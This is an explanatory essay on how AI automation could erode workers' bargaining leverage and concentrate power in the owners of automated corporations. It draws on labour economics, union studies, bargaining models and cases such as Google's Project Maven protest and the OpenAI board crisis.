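# Workers' loss of bargaining power and the concentration of power in automated corporations

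## What is the worry, and what is bargaining leverage?

Workers' bargaining power is the influence they have over their employer because the employer needs their work. It affects wages and hours, and sometimes larger matters, such as which customers a company serves or what it asks of a government. Since about 2022, some economists and AI researchers have argued that artificial intelligence could take this influence away. They argue that if AI systems and robots do the work, the people who control companies will no longer have to bargain with anyone inside them, and fewer people will hold economic and political power.

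If the management of a company with 100,000 employees decided to sell face-recognition software to a government that jails its critics, several thousand engineers might object. They could sign a letter, refuse the assignment, talk to a journalist, threaten to strike or leave for a competitor. Management might go ahead anyway, but it would have to weigh the profit from the contract against a late product and a year of recruiting. If AI systems did the engineering, sales and support instead, a few dozen people might direct them, each with a well-paid job and probably shares in the company. If one of them resigned over the contract, the software would ship no later. Outsiders could still vote and buy from someone else, but fewer insiders would be there to warn them, and nobody inside could stop the deal by refusing to work on it.

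The engineers in the company of 100,000 have bargaining leverage, which is the ability to win a concession by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Workers who cannot miss a week's pay cannot credibly threaten to strike, and even a credible threat to quit wins nothing from an employer who can fill the job within days. Leverage therefore depends heavily on each side's fallback, meaning what it has left if the two reach no agreement (economists also call this the outside option). The workers bargain with the owners, the people who control a company's capital and decide what it does, whether as founders, large shareholders or executives acting for them. A company is an automated corporation once AI systems and machines do most or all of the work that employees used to do.

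Power is concentrated when a few people make the important decisions and others cannot check or replace them. The second condition is harder to meet, because although a few people already run every large company, most of them are somewhat accountable to staff, customers, courts and competitors.

The labour share comes up throughout this debate. It is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to owners of capital. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put it at around 60 percent of US output and said it had been remarkably stable for over a century. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) pointed to growing evidence of a decline. Both can be right if the decline is recent and small compared with the century-long average. The labour share is only an indirect measure of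 bargaining leverage. Workers can use leverage to win higher wages, among other things, but a well-paid workforce may still have no say over what its employer does.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people can do when an organisation disappoints them. They can use exit, which means leaving, or voice, which means complaining in the hope of a change. A diner whose soup is too salty can go to another restaurant or complain to the chef.

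Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, applied the distinction to jobs. Exit means quitting, and voice means talking to the employer about conditions that ought to change. They gave two reasons why voice seldom works for one person alone. First, lighting, safety and the speed of a production line affect everybody in the building, so each worker is tempted to let a colleague complain. Second, the employer can fire whoever complains. US law, as they described it, protects workers from retaliation when they act together, but not when one protests alone. They therefore saw unions as the vehicle for collective voice.

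They also noticed that exit is limited as a signal, because a company learns from it what its most mobile workers want and very little about the rest. An employer without a union responds mainly to workers who are about to leave, typically the young and mobile, and can to some extent ignore older staff who have too much to lose by moving.

Both routes depend on the employer's need for its workers' labor. A resignation hurts the employer only if the person is costly to replace, and a complaint has more force when a resignation or strike may follow. Both routes weaken in an automated corporation because almost no workers are left to quit or complain.

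Customers can also complain, stop buying, or buy from someone else, and they keep these options when a company automates. This gives them consumer leverage. In a boycott, they leave and say why. But their position differs from that of employees. Leaving requires another seller worth going to, and customers rarely see what happens inside a company until someone who works there tells them. They are also scattered, so they are, if anything, more tempted than factory workers to let others make the effort.

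### The argument, step by step

Stated as a chain, the worry runs as follows.

1. Companies need workers. Without people to design, build, carry, repair and sell, a company has nothing to offer, and those people can quit, strike or refuse. The labour share bears on this step, and so does the damage that strikes and mass resignations do.
2. This need limits what owners can do, in the workplace and beyond it. The relevant evidence is a record of cases: plans that owners dropped because staff resisted, and plans they carried through regardless.
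3. Automation removes the need. Economic models can show whether workers weaken steadily or keep their leverage until the last human task disappears. Figures on hiring, wages and labour disputes from 2025 and 2026 can show whether anything has begun.
4. No other check fully replaces it. Voters, courts, regulators, competitors and customers restrain companies too, and the question is how well they would do so alone. The results of boycotts bear on this, along with the record of corporate lobbying and the history of governments that did not depend on their people's work.
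5. So power concentrates in the owners of automated corporations.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is also the easiest to doubt. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and a legislature can tax or break up a company that has no employees. The usual reply is that votes have influenced governments partly because governments also needed the voters' labour and taxes. Historical evidence can support or weaken that claim.

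The second step is weaker, because workers use their leverage for their own ends, which are not always the public's. A coal company's workers, for example, may well side with its owners against a pollution rule. In such cases, the public loses less when workers lose their leverage.

Past automation seems to count against the third step. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recounts that about 250 years ago 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. Machines then took over nearly all of the farm work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. While machines did only part of a job, workers became more valuable because they could concentrate on the rest. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat. Displaced farmhands could do factory work that no machine could yet do, but he expects AI to be good at the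 new jobs too, because it covers such a wide range of mental abilities. He also argues that the gaps in its abilities won't keep people employed for long, since developers find each weakness and train the next model on it.

AI can already do a good deal of the work that people do at a computer, and it is improving fast, but a company that dismissed everyone today would still fail. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects drawn from paid work on the freelance platform Upwork, which took people 29 hours on average. In October 2025 the best AI system completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard that a client would accept. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch news report. The index leaves out physical work and direct dealings with clients. Whole jobs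 are harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks, from graphic design to planning research, and marked the results as it would mark a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 percent for the two leading models in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round with newer models and found that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

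### Four versions of the argument

Brynjolfsson's version of the worry starts with bargaining inside the firm. Economists who study contracts have shown that whoever controls an indispensable asset can command a higher income and a say in decisions. For most of history, one such asset was know-how, which employers could not buy outright because it was in workers' heads. Once know-how is in software, a company can own, copy and concentrate it. In Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, people without power cannot improve their position because machines imitate what they do and the owners no longer need them.

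He thinks the trap is avoidable. Companies can use AI to automate what people do or to augment people, letting them do things they never could before, and augmented workers stay indispensable. He blames technologists, managers and governments for favouring automation. In 2021, for example, the top US tax rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Some of his confidence rested on a 2018 study with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, which examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. The finding may still hold for whole occupations, but it is less reassuring now that a model can finish a week's freelance project unaided.

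Kulveit and colleagues look beyond the firm to the economy, culture and the state together. They distinguish two ways people keep these systems working in their interest. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. Implicit control exists because economies and governments have needed human labour and thought to function, so a system that treated people badly enough would damage itself. A government needs soldiers and officials, for example, and they can refuse orders. They consider implicit control more important and harder to notice, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A strike involves both kinds of control, since workers call it deliberately but it succeeds only because the employer relies on them.

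Their account only partly supports the five steps above. It doesn't require owners to scheme, since competition alone would push companies and states to replace people. It also ends differently, because power may pass from workers to the AI systems that come to make investment and hiring decisions, in which case the owners lose control too.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who coined the phrase "intelligence curse" in 2025, argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and people can threaten a ruler's hold on power. AI would supply revenue without people's work, much as oil does for some states, so the motive to pay for schools, salaries or welfare would fade. Of the four accounts, this is the bleakest about living standards, since it expects people who have lost their economic use to become poor by default. It also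 depends most on the assumption that powerful institutions act on little besides revenue and survival. Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can break the pattern.

In a few paragraphs of a long essay, Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working without that economic leverage. He worries that private wealth will become so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy. John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of the Gilded Age, had a fortune worth about 2 percent of US output. The same fraction today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion, before AI has had most of its economic effect. He says others have already made the claim about democracy, and he adds no evidence for it. The claim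 is still of some interest coming from him, because his company, Anthropic, is one of those that would hold the power he describes.

### Poverty, coups and disobedient machines

Three other fears often travel with this one, and it helps to keep them apart.

The closest worry to this one is poverty, but people can lose bargaining power without being poor. Imagine that AI makes a country very rich and its government pays every household a comfortable income that doesn't depend on work. Then the government, or the companies that fund it, decides to cut the payment by a third. Households can protest and vote, but they have no work to withhold. Brynjolfsson argues that in any economy that runs without people's work and shares the proceeds with them, the recipients would be in a "weak bargaining position" to stop a later change that left them with little. He cites free trade as a warning, because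 economists proposed opening markets and compensating those who lost out, but the winners reneged once they had gained power. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case in which people keep their purchasing power while their influence shrinks. They add that redistribution would give the state economic leverage over the people who live on it.

Amodei rightly discusses rule by force, such as a military coup, separately from economic concentration, which requires no violence and perhaps no lawbreaking. Owners could hire fewer people, earn more, and spend some of the proceeds on political influence, all of which is legal in most democracies today.

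The worry is mostly about AI systems that obey their owners, not ones that turn against them. Human staff delay work, leak documents and sometimes walk out, while an AI workforce that did exactly as its owners told it would not resist them in these ways. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that methods for making each AI system follow its designers' intentions, the main focus of AI safety research, would not be enough to prevent the outcome they describe.

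## How do workers limit what companies can do?

Workers can restrain an owner by striking, leaving for another job, refusing or exposing a particular project, or acting in politics through their unions. Strikes, resignations and refusals put pressure on one employer at a time, but a union that helps elect a legislature can change the rules for every employer, including companies whose staff have never organised.

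Labour scholars distinguish two sources of workers' leverage, following a 2000 article on class compromise by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Structural power comes from a worker's place in the economy, and associational power comes from organisation, for example in a union or a party. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver divided structural power into two types. Workers have marketplace power if their skills are scarce or other jobs are plentiful. They have workplace power if stopping their work would disrupt work elsewhere, as when crane operators strike in a port.

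Automation directly threatens structural power because it gives employers another way to get the work done. Its effect on associational power is less obvious. Retired people have no labour to withhold, but politicians in many democracies are still wary of offending them. Much therefore depends on whether workers' organisations could survive once employers no longer need their members' labour.

### Strikes and resignations

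In the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, occupied a few General Motors plants that made parts the rest of the company needed, and car production largely stopped. The strike showed workplace power in Silver's sense, but it might have failed without political luck. General Motors obtained a court order to clear the buildings, but Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, who had won office with union support, used the National Guard to keep the two sides apart instead of evicting the strikers. After 44 days the company recognised the United Auto Workers.

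In 1938 the Supreme Court weakened the position of American strikers by accepting that a company may permanently replace employees who strike over pay or conditions. Estlund, in *Losing Leverage* (2023), notes that almost no other advanced industrial democracy allows this. US employers have used or threatened permanent replacement more often since the 1970s, and she counts it among the reasons why strikes nearly vanished from private-sector bargaining disputes. Employees ask for less when they know that the company could replace them, even if it never does. Similarly, some companies without a union pay more because they know that their staff could form one.

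US law also discourages strikes over anything but the strikers' own terms of employment. It generally protects a walkout over wages or safety, but gives much less protection to one over what the company sells and to whom. Since 1947 it has barred most secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on one company by disrupting another that does business with it. An American union that wanted to strike on behalf of the general public would therefore usually have little legal protection.

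Workers can quit without organising and without legal protection. Estlund argues that the power this gives them depends on whether it would be harder for the employee to find a comparable job or for the employer to find a comparable employee. She thinks it is harder for most employees without scarce skills, which puts them in a weak position. The balance shifts with the state of the economy. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to unions, points to the late 1990s, when wages grew well even as the internet spread and productivity growth picked up, because unemployment was low enough that workers could find other jobs.

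The chance to leave can also strengthen the workers who stay. *Between Government and Market* (Kaplan and Naidu 2024), a survey of research on unions and politics, describes a study of nineteenth-century Sweden by Karadja and Prawitz (2019). Frosts drove more people to emigrate from some districts than from others, which let researchers separate the effect of emigration from other differences between the districts. Where more people had left, those who remained joined unions, struck and voted for the Social Democrats in greater numbers, and their municipalities were more likely to widen the right to vote. Employers in those districts had fewer workers to choose from, and workers had the believable option of leaving for America.

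### Refusal and disclosure

An employee who objects to a project can decline to work on it. If colleagues are willing to take over, this has very little effect on the company, so refusal works mainly when many people refuse together or when the objector has rare skills.

Even employees who are easy to replace can disclose what they have seen. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave journalists and US authorities thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Facebook could easily have filled her job, but replacing her would not have taken back what she had read and copied. Soon after the first articles appeared, the company paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children.

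Workers' ability to limit a company by leaking information depends on how many of them there are. A company that has automated nine in ten jobs may still be unable to operate without the remaining workers, but it has fewer potential witnesses and can trace a leak more easily.

### Unions as political organisations

American unions spend heavily on politics. Matzat and Schmeißer (2022), in *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?*, cite estimates that unions spent $700 million in 2010 and $1.8 billion in 2020, although the two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. In 2010 unions also employed more than 3,000 full-time political staff. They use this money and staff to fund candidates, knock on doors and lobby legislators.

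The money unions spend on politics comes largely from dues, which members pay partly because the union wins them something at work. Kaplan and Naidu describe a two-period model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that builds on this link. In the first period, a union raises its members' wages and distorts the economy. In the second, it has the means to oppose business lobbying, and the country can end up better off overall. A reformer who broke the union to remove the distortion would also remove that opposition. If the model is right, automation could weaken the opposition without anyone intending it. Once a union can no longer win anything from employers, it may struggle to pay for politics, so the comparison with retired people is less reassuring than it seems.

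Researchers can use US right-to-work laws to test how much this political activity achieves. A union bargains for everyone in the workplace it represents, and without such a law its contract can require all of them to contribute to the cost. Under a right-to-work law, employees can stop paying and still receive the benefits of the contract. The union then has less money and must spend more of it on keeping members. The laws therefore reduce associational power but leave structural power roughly unchanged, because they don't make employees easier to replace.

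States that pass right-to-work laws tend to differ from other states beforehand, for instance by being poorer and less urban. To account for this, Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Using about 200 counties and the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016, they measured how much voting in a county under a new right-to-work law diverged from voting in its neighbour after the law came in. This comparison removes the effects of national swings, which affect both counties, and of lasting differences between them. The estimate is based on the border counties of the seven states that adopted a law during the period.

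After a law passed, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to the county across the border, and turnout fell by 2 points. In 2016, Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin and Michigan, two of the seven states, by less than a point each. The vote-share result held when Feigenbaum and colleagues accounted for strict voter-identification laws and for other conservative bills passed around the same time. The turnout result is less certain because it shrank and became much less precise in the second check.

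The evidence for the mechanism comes only from statewide data, so it is weaker. Private-sector unions' share of campaign contributions fell by 1 to 2 percentage points, and all unions' share fell by 2.5 to 3 points. Workers outside the professions and management became 11 points less likely to report that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting, with no clear change among professionals and managers. Democrats' share of state legislative seats was later 5 to 11 points lower, and state policy moved to the right, including on the minimum wage.

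Votes for a party are only a rough guide to workers' influence. A closer measure is whether members of the House of Representatives vote as their poorer constituents want, which Becher and Stegmueller (2020) studied in *Reducing Unequal Representation*. They matched 27 House votes from 2005 to 2012, on matters such as the minimum wage and the Affordable Care Act, to a survey in which 223,000 people had said how they would vote on the same bills. They then estimated the views of the richest and poorest thirds of each district, and counted union members from the reports that unions must file with the Department of Labor.

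The working paper *Curbing Unequal Representation* (2019) finds that unions narrow the gap between legislators' responsiveness to rich and poor constituents. In its baseline estimate, when support for a bill among a district's richest third rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the representative became 13.6 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The same rise among the poorest third added 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in union membership raised responsiveness to the poor by about 6 to 8 points, and legislators in districts with relatively strong unions responded about equally to rich and poor.

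Districts with strong unions might simply be places where people organise well and politicians listen. To account for this, Becher and Stegmueller used mining jobs in the 1950s to predict union membership today. Nearly all coal and metal mines had unions in the mid-twentieth century, and unions then spread to other local industries. Mine locations depended on geology, so the link between mining and union membership today has little to do with recent politics. The result held when they used only the differences in membership that mining predicted. It is still in tension with the findings of Gilens and Page (2014), who concluded in a well-known study of national policy that mass-membership interest groups, including unions, have little or no independent influence. Part of the explanation may be that Becher and Stegmueller looked at how individual legislators vote, and a legislator can vote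 as the poor would like on a bill that fails.

### Do unions change minds?

Researchers agree less about how unions get these results. One possibility is that unions persuade managers. Matzat and Schmeißer matched 6,063 workplace votes on whether to unionise with 357,000 campaign donations, and compared workplaces where the union won with those where it lost. In the six years after a union victory, the gap between workers' donations to Democrats and to Republicans moved 12 percentage points in the Democrats' favour. The gap for managers moved 20 points in the same direction, and managers gave less to corporate political committees. The shift appeared among individuals who had donated both before and after the vote, so a change of staff cannot explain it. If managers do come to see politics more as their workers do, then unions have a way to restrain companies without threatening them.

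*The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan, 2025) finds that joining a union barely changes people's political attitudes or participation. Yan compared people who joined a union with people who did not, using 14 surveys from 1956 to 2022 that each questioned the same people repeatedly and together covered 49,638 people. In many cases the data were good enough to rule out even modest effects. He also reports that a prominent earlier finding did not hold up. *The wind of no change* (2024) finds a similar pattern in Germany and the United Kingdom, where unions mostly attract people who already share their politics. Membership there moves wage earners slightly to the left but no longer shifts working-class members.

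Yan's finding is only limited evidence against the county comparison, because he tested whether membership changes members themselves. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested what happens to an area when its unions have less money. Unions can use money to canvass people who have never been members, or to pay for advertisements and lobbyists. Matzat and Schmeißer's result is harder to reconcile with Yan's, but they studied donors, who are few and unusually political, and what influences donors may not influence ordinary members. This disagreement probably matters less to the question of corporate power than it does to political scientists. If unions work mainly through money and staff, losing dues weakens them more than it would if decades of membership had left people with lasting convictions.

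### Worker power and profits

Workers with leverage can capture more rent, which is the part of a wage above what they could earn elsewhere. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that US workers have lost much of this ability over the past generation. In their view, the loss explains why profits and share prices rose while wages grew slowly, and why unemployment could fall so low without setting off inflation. They found lower wages and higher profit shares where measures of worker power had fallen, using data on individuals, industries and states.

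By the 2010s these rents had shrunk to 6 percent of what US companies outside finance produced, according to VoxEU's *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, and the fall was large enough to account for the whole decline in the labour share in that part of the economy. Shrinking rents also predicted what happened in each industry much better than growing concentration did, which counts against the main rival explanation, that a few dominant companies in each industry could raise prices and keep the proceeds. The Brookings Institution's summary, *Declining worker power and American economic performance*, adds that Stansbury and Summers saw little sign that workers had fewer employers to choose from.

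*Monopoly Myths* (2020), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, denies that labour's lost share of national income went to profits. It cites official figures in which almost all of that share turns up as rental income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, and as badly measured self-employment income. The two sides are partly measuring different things. Homeowners' notional rent counts towards national income but does not appear in company accounts, so income can shift towards profits within the corporate sector while shifting towards housing in the country as a whole. ITIF's point still means that the fall in the national labour share should not be read as a direct transfer from workers to shareholders.

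EPI blames policy for most of workers' lost leverage. Governments let employers fight unions harder, left the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerated high unemployment. Estlund puts more weight on outsourcing, which since the 1970s has let large companies replace their own cleaners, drivers and factory workers with a contractor's cheaper ones. On both accounts, workers lost ground while companies still needed millions of them. Even when companies need labour in general, a particular group of workers has little leverage if the law and the labour market make that group easy to replace. If AI reduces workers' leverage, as people fear, it would therefore reduce leverage that was already weak, at least in the United States.

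### When technology workers object

Most of this evidence concerns pay and elections, but employees may also object to what their company does to other people, as in the face-recognition contract imagined earlier. The best-known real example is the protest by Google employees against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

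The Google employees who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, were a small fraction of the company's workforce, but every large technology company was then competing for people who could build AI systems. The contract was also small by Google's standards, so the company lost little revenue by giving way. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a much larger cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. It had cut about 12,000 jobs the year before, so threats to leave probably worried executives less than in 2018. The employees had won a real concession in 2018, but they had no way to stop Google from dropping the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025.

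Staff at OpenAI showed far more leverage in November 2023. The board, which then controlled the company through a non-profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered all of them jobs. The employees therefore had an excellent fallback, while the board had almost none because OpenAI could do little without its staff. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

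OpenAI's employees were able to overrule the board because the company could not do without them. This shows how much leverage workers can have, but it also complicates the hope that employees will keep powerful people in check, since the board was the only body that could dismiss Altman. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion. They argued that the board had shown it was incapable of overseeing the company, and they may have been right, but nobody outside the company had a say.

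AI workers have since turned to governments too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their inside knowledge gave the warning weight, and they asked for rules that would bind all the companies at once, which no single workforce could win by striking. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. The letter came first, but it may not have influenced any of them. Executives can have their own reasons to welcome regulation. When Amodei outlined legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve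 the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Workers who object in small numbers are much more exposed to dismissal. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

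Outsiders cannot settle whether OpenAI enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that most employers have, as its account implies, or punished the researchers for keeping an independent evaluator informed, as theirs implies. The effect on colleagues may be similar either way, because staff who are unsure what is allowed will tend to avoid anything that might be forbidden. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

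### Whose interests do workers defend?

Workers' leverage would protect the public interest if workers reliably used it that way, but their record is mixed. American unions have a fairly good record on economic policy. Becher and Stegmueller cite work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who compared national unions' public positions with opinion polls on several hundred issues and found that the unions' positions most closely matched the views of less well-off Americans. A higher minimum wage, for example, benefits many people who have never paid union dues. In the 1960s the United Auto Workers also helped to fund the March on Washington and bail for jailed civil-rights protesters, neither of which raised car workers' pay.

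Unions have used the same power to exclude other workers, as when the American Federation of Labor backed laws against Chinese workers in the late nineteenth century. On trade, unions often defend their members' industry at the expense of everyone who buys its products. Kaplan and Naidu describe a survey by Kim and Margalit (2017) of 4,000 workers in industries exposed to world trade. Union members were more protectionist than comparable nonunion colleagues. When the United Auto Workers took a new position on a trade agreement with South Korea, its members' support for the agreement shifted by about 40 percentage points, while other workers' views did not change. In a case like that, the union and the company's owners may well be lobbying for the same thing, and if so, the union adds to corporate influence.

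Workers can check a company even without good motives, because an owner who needs thousands of people to keep working has to persuade them, and some plans are hard to defend even to people who would profit from them. This explains why the Maven letter worked even though its signatories had no democratic mandate and were far better paid than the average American. But this check depends on staff and owners wanting different things, and companies can bring their aims closer by paying in shares, hiring people who like the mission and letting doubters leave. OpenAI had done much of this by November 2023, when its employees, who had more leverage than almost any workforce in the country, used it on behalf of the man who ran the company.

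## How does automation weaken workers' leverage?

An employer and a worker who are settling a wage each have a limit. The worker will refuse anything below what another job would pay, and the employer will refuse to pay so much that it would do better without the worker. Economists often model the outcome by giving each side its fallback and then dividing whatever the two gain by agreeing:

*wage = worker's fallback + worker's share × joint gain*

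*joint gain = output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback*

Suppose an engineer produces $200,000 worth of work a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. If nobody else can do the job, the company gets nothing without the engineer, so the two gain $140,000 by working together. If they split that gain equally, the engineer earns $60,000 plus $70,000, or $130,000. The company keeps the other $70,000, which it would lose if the engineer left.

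Then an AI system that can do the same job goes on sale for $100,000 a year. The company could replace the engineer with it and still make $100,000, so it has much less reason to pay well. If the AI's price falls to $60,000, the company does equally well with or without the engineer, who has nothing left to bargain with.

| Yearly price of AI that can do the job | Company's fallback | Joint gain | Wage | Company's loss if the engineer leaves |
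|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI | $0 | $140,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 | $140,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 |

With AI at $100,000, the company never buys it, because the engineer is cheaper. But having the option to buy it saves the company $50,000 a year in wages. The wage also no longer depends on the value of the engineer's output, since it is now halfway between the engineer's fallback and the price of the AI. If better tools doubled the value of the work, whether the engineer or the AI did it, the company would keep the whole increase.

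Other employers will probably automate too, which lowers the engineer's fallback. If it fell to $40,000 while the AI still cost $100,000, the wage would be $70,000. The engineer's departure would then cost the company $30,000, more than before, but only because the company would be paying the engineer less. The threat to leave would be harder to believe because the engineer would have worse alternatives.

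### A threat that works unused

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2021) models the threat of automation across the whole US labour market. A company with an unfilled job first finds out what it would cost to automate it, and installs a robot if the cost is low enough. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if it finds nobody suitable, it keeps the vacancy and may automate it later. The option to automate later makes a vacancy less of a problem, so the company can hold out for a lower wage "even if robots are not actually adopted".

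The threat of automation is strongest in a boom, when workers are hard to find and automating a job is most profitable. Low unemployment, which helped American workers in the late 1990s, would therefore help them less today. Workers can lose leverage even when jobs are plentiful. The model doesn't produce mass unemployment, because companies that can turn to a robot if hiring fails create more jobs than they otherwise would.

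The two economists, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018. An earlier summary, *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), estimates that the labour share would have been about 59.5 percent at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average. The actual share was about 56 percent, down from 63 percent in 2000, so automation would explain roughly half of the fall.

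That figure comes from a model, and another of the model's main results shrank when the paper was revised. In the 2021 version, the number of vacancies per unemployed person varied 37 times as much as wages did. Removing automation from the model cut that ratio by three quarters, to about 9. A summary of a February 2023 revision of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* puts the drop at 36 percent. Leduc and Liu (2024) still call the mechanism quantitatively important in the published article, but the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size.

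Evidence from outside the model mostly supports the view that automation weakens workers' leverage. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used US survey data and an index of how easily each occupation could be automated, and found that the threat of automation lowered wages and reduced the reward for experience. But occupations that are easy to automate may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, gives more convincing evidence by isolating the effect of robots in German manufacturing, using robot adoption in other rich European countries to predict each German region's exposure. Greater exposure gave employers more power over workers in routine jobs, but only in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.

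Arnoud, by contrast, found a larger effect where unions were stronger. Both results are plausible under the bargaining model. The threat of automation can only take away the part of a wage above the worker's fallback, and that part is usually larger for unionised workers. But a strong union may also be able to stop an employer from automating, which would weaken the threat. Nobody has shown which effect is generally larger.

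Basso and Rachedi found that inflation responded less to unemployment in US metropolitan areas with more robots, according to an abstract reprinted in National Affairs' *real work*. This indirectly supports the idea that automation weakens workers' leverage, since one would expect this pattern if workers there were slower to demand raises in good times. But other things can also dampen inflation, and the link to bargaining comes from Basso and Rachedi's model.

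Companies may also prepare for automation by hiring less. Huetsch found that employment fell faster among exposed workers who had a union, and that younger workers lost more than older ones. He argues that where dismissing people is costly, companies shrink in advance by leaving posts empty. A union can therefore protect its current members and still lose leverage, because fewer workers are left who could strike.

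### Keeping the work going during a strike

In a strike, each side tries to go without income for longer than the other. Suppose 1,000 engineers like the one above stop work for ten weeks and go without pay. The company loses about $13.5 million in profit if it has no substitute for them, but about $3.8 million if it can switch to AI at $100,000 per job per year.

A company could defeat a strike with an AI system that can't replace the strikers permanently, as long as the system keeps customers from leaving until the strikers' savings run out. Even a system too clumsy or expensive for everyday use could be enough. It probably couldn't take over on the first morning of the strike, but once it is running, the company can add copies for the price of the computing, whereas it has to recruit and train human strikebreakers, who also have to cross a picket line.

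When about 675,000 employees of the telephone company AT&T went on strike for three weeks in August 1983, most calls that people dialled themselves went through as usual because automatic exchanges connected them. Managers covered some of the remaining work, but customers who needed an operator, a repair or a new line had to wait. According to Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), a policy brief by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, a nineteenth-century American undertaker named Almon Strowger invented an automatic exchange to get rid of operators. He allegedly believed that the local operator was sending his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. The job of switchboard operator, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared.

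The law may not give strikers much protection against machines. Many countries restrict the use of replacement workers during a strike, but legislators wrote those rules with human replacements in mind. In 2017 Spain's Constitutional Court held that Telemadrid, a public broadcaster, did not violate the right to strike when its non-striking staff used equipment it already owned to show a football match during a general strike in 2010.

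### The last people a company cannot do without

AT&T had automated its calls but not its repairs, so it still needed repair workers. Economists call a task like repair a bottleneck because everything else has to wait for it. Partial automation can increase the leverage of workers at a bottleneck.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers on the original terms, with no substitute for them. It then automates 95 of their jobs at $60,000 each, but can sell nothing without the other five. Its output is still worth $20 million a year, and the AI costs $5.7 million. The five could earn $300,000 between them elsewhere. If they bargain together, the joint gain is $14 million, and an equal split with the company brings each engineer's pay to $1.46 million. If they walked out, the company would lose $7 million a year, the same amount it would have lost if all 100 had left before the automation, so the five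 now have the leverage the whole workforce used to have.

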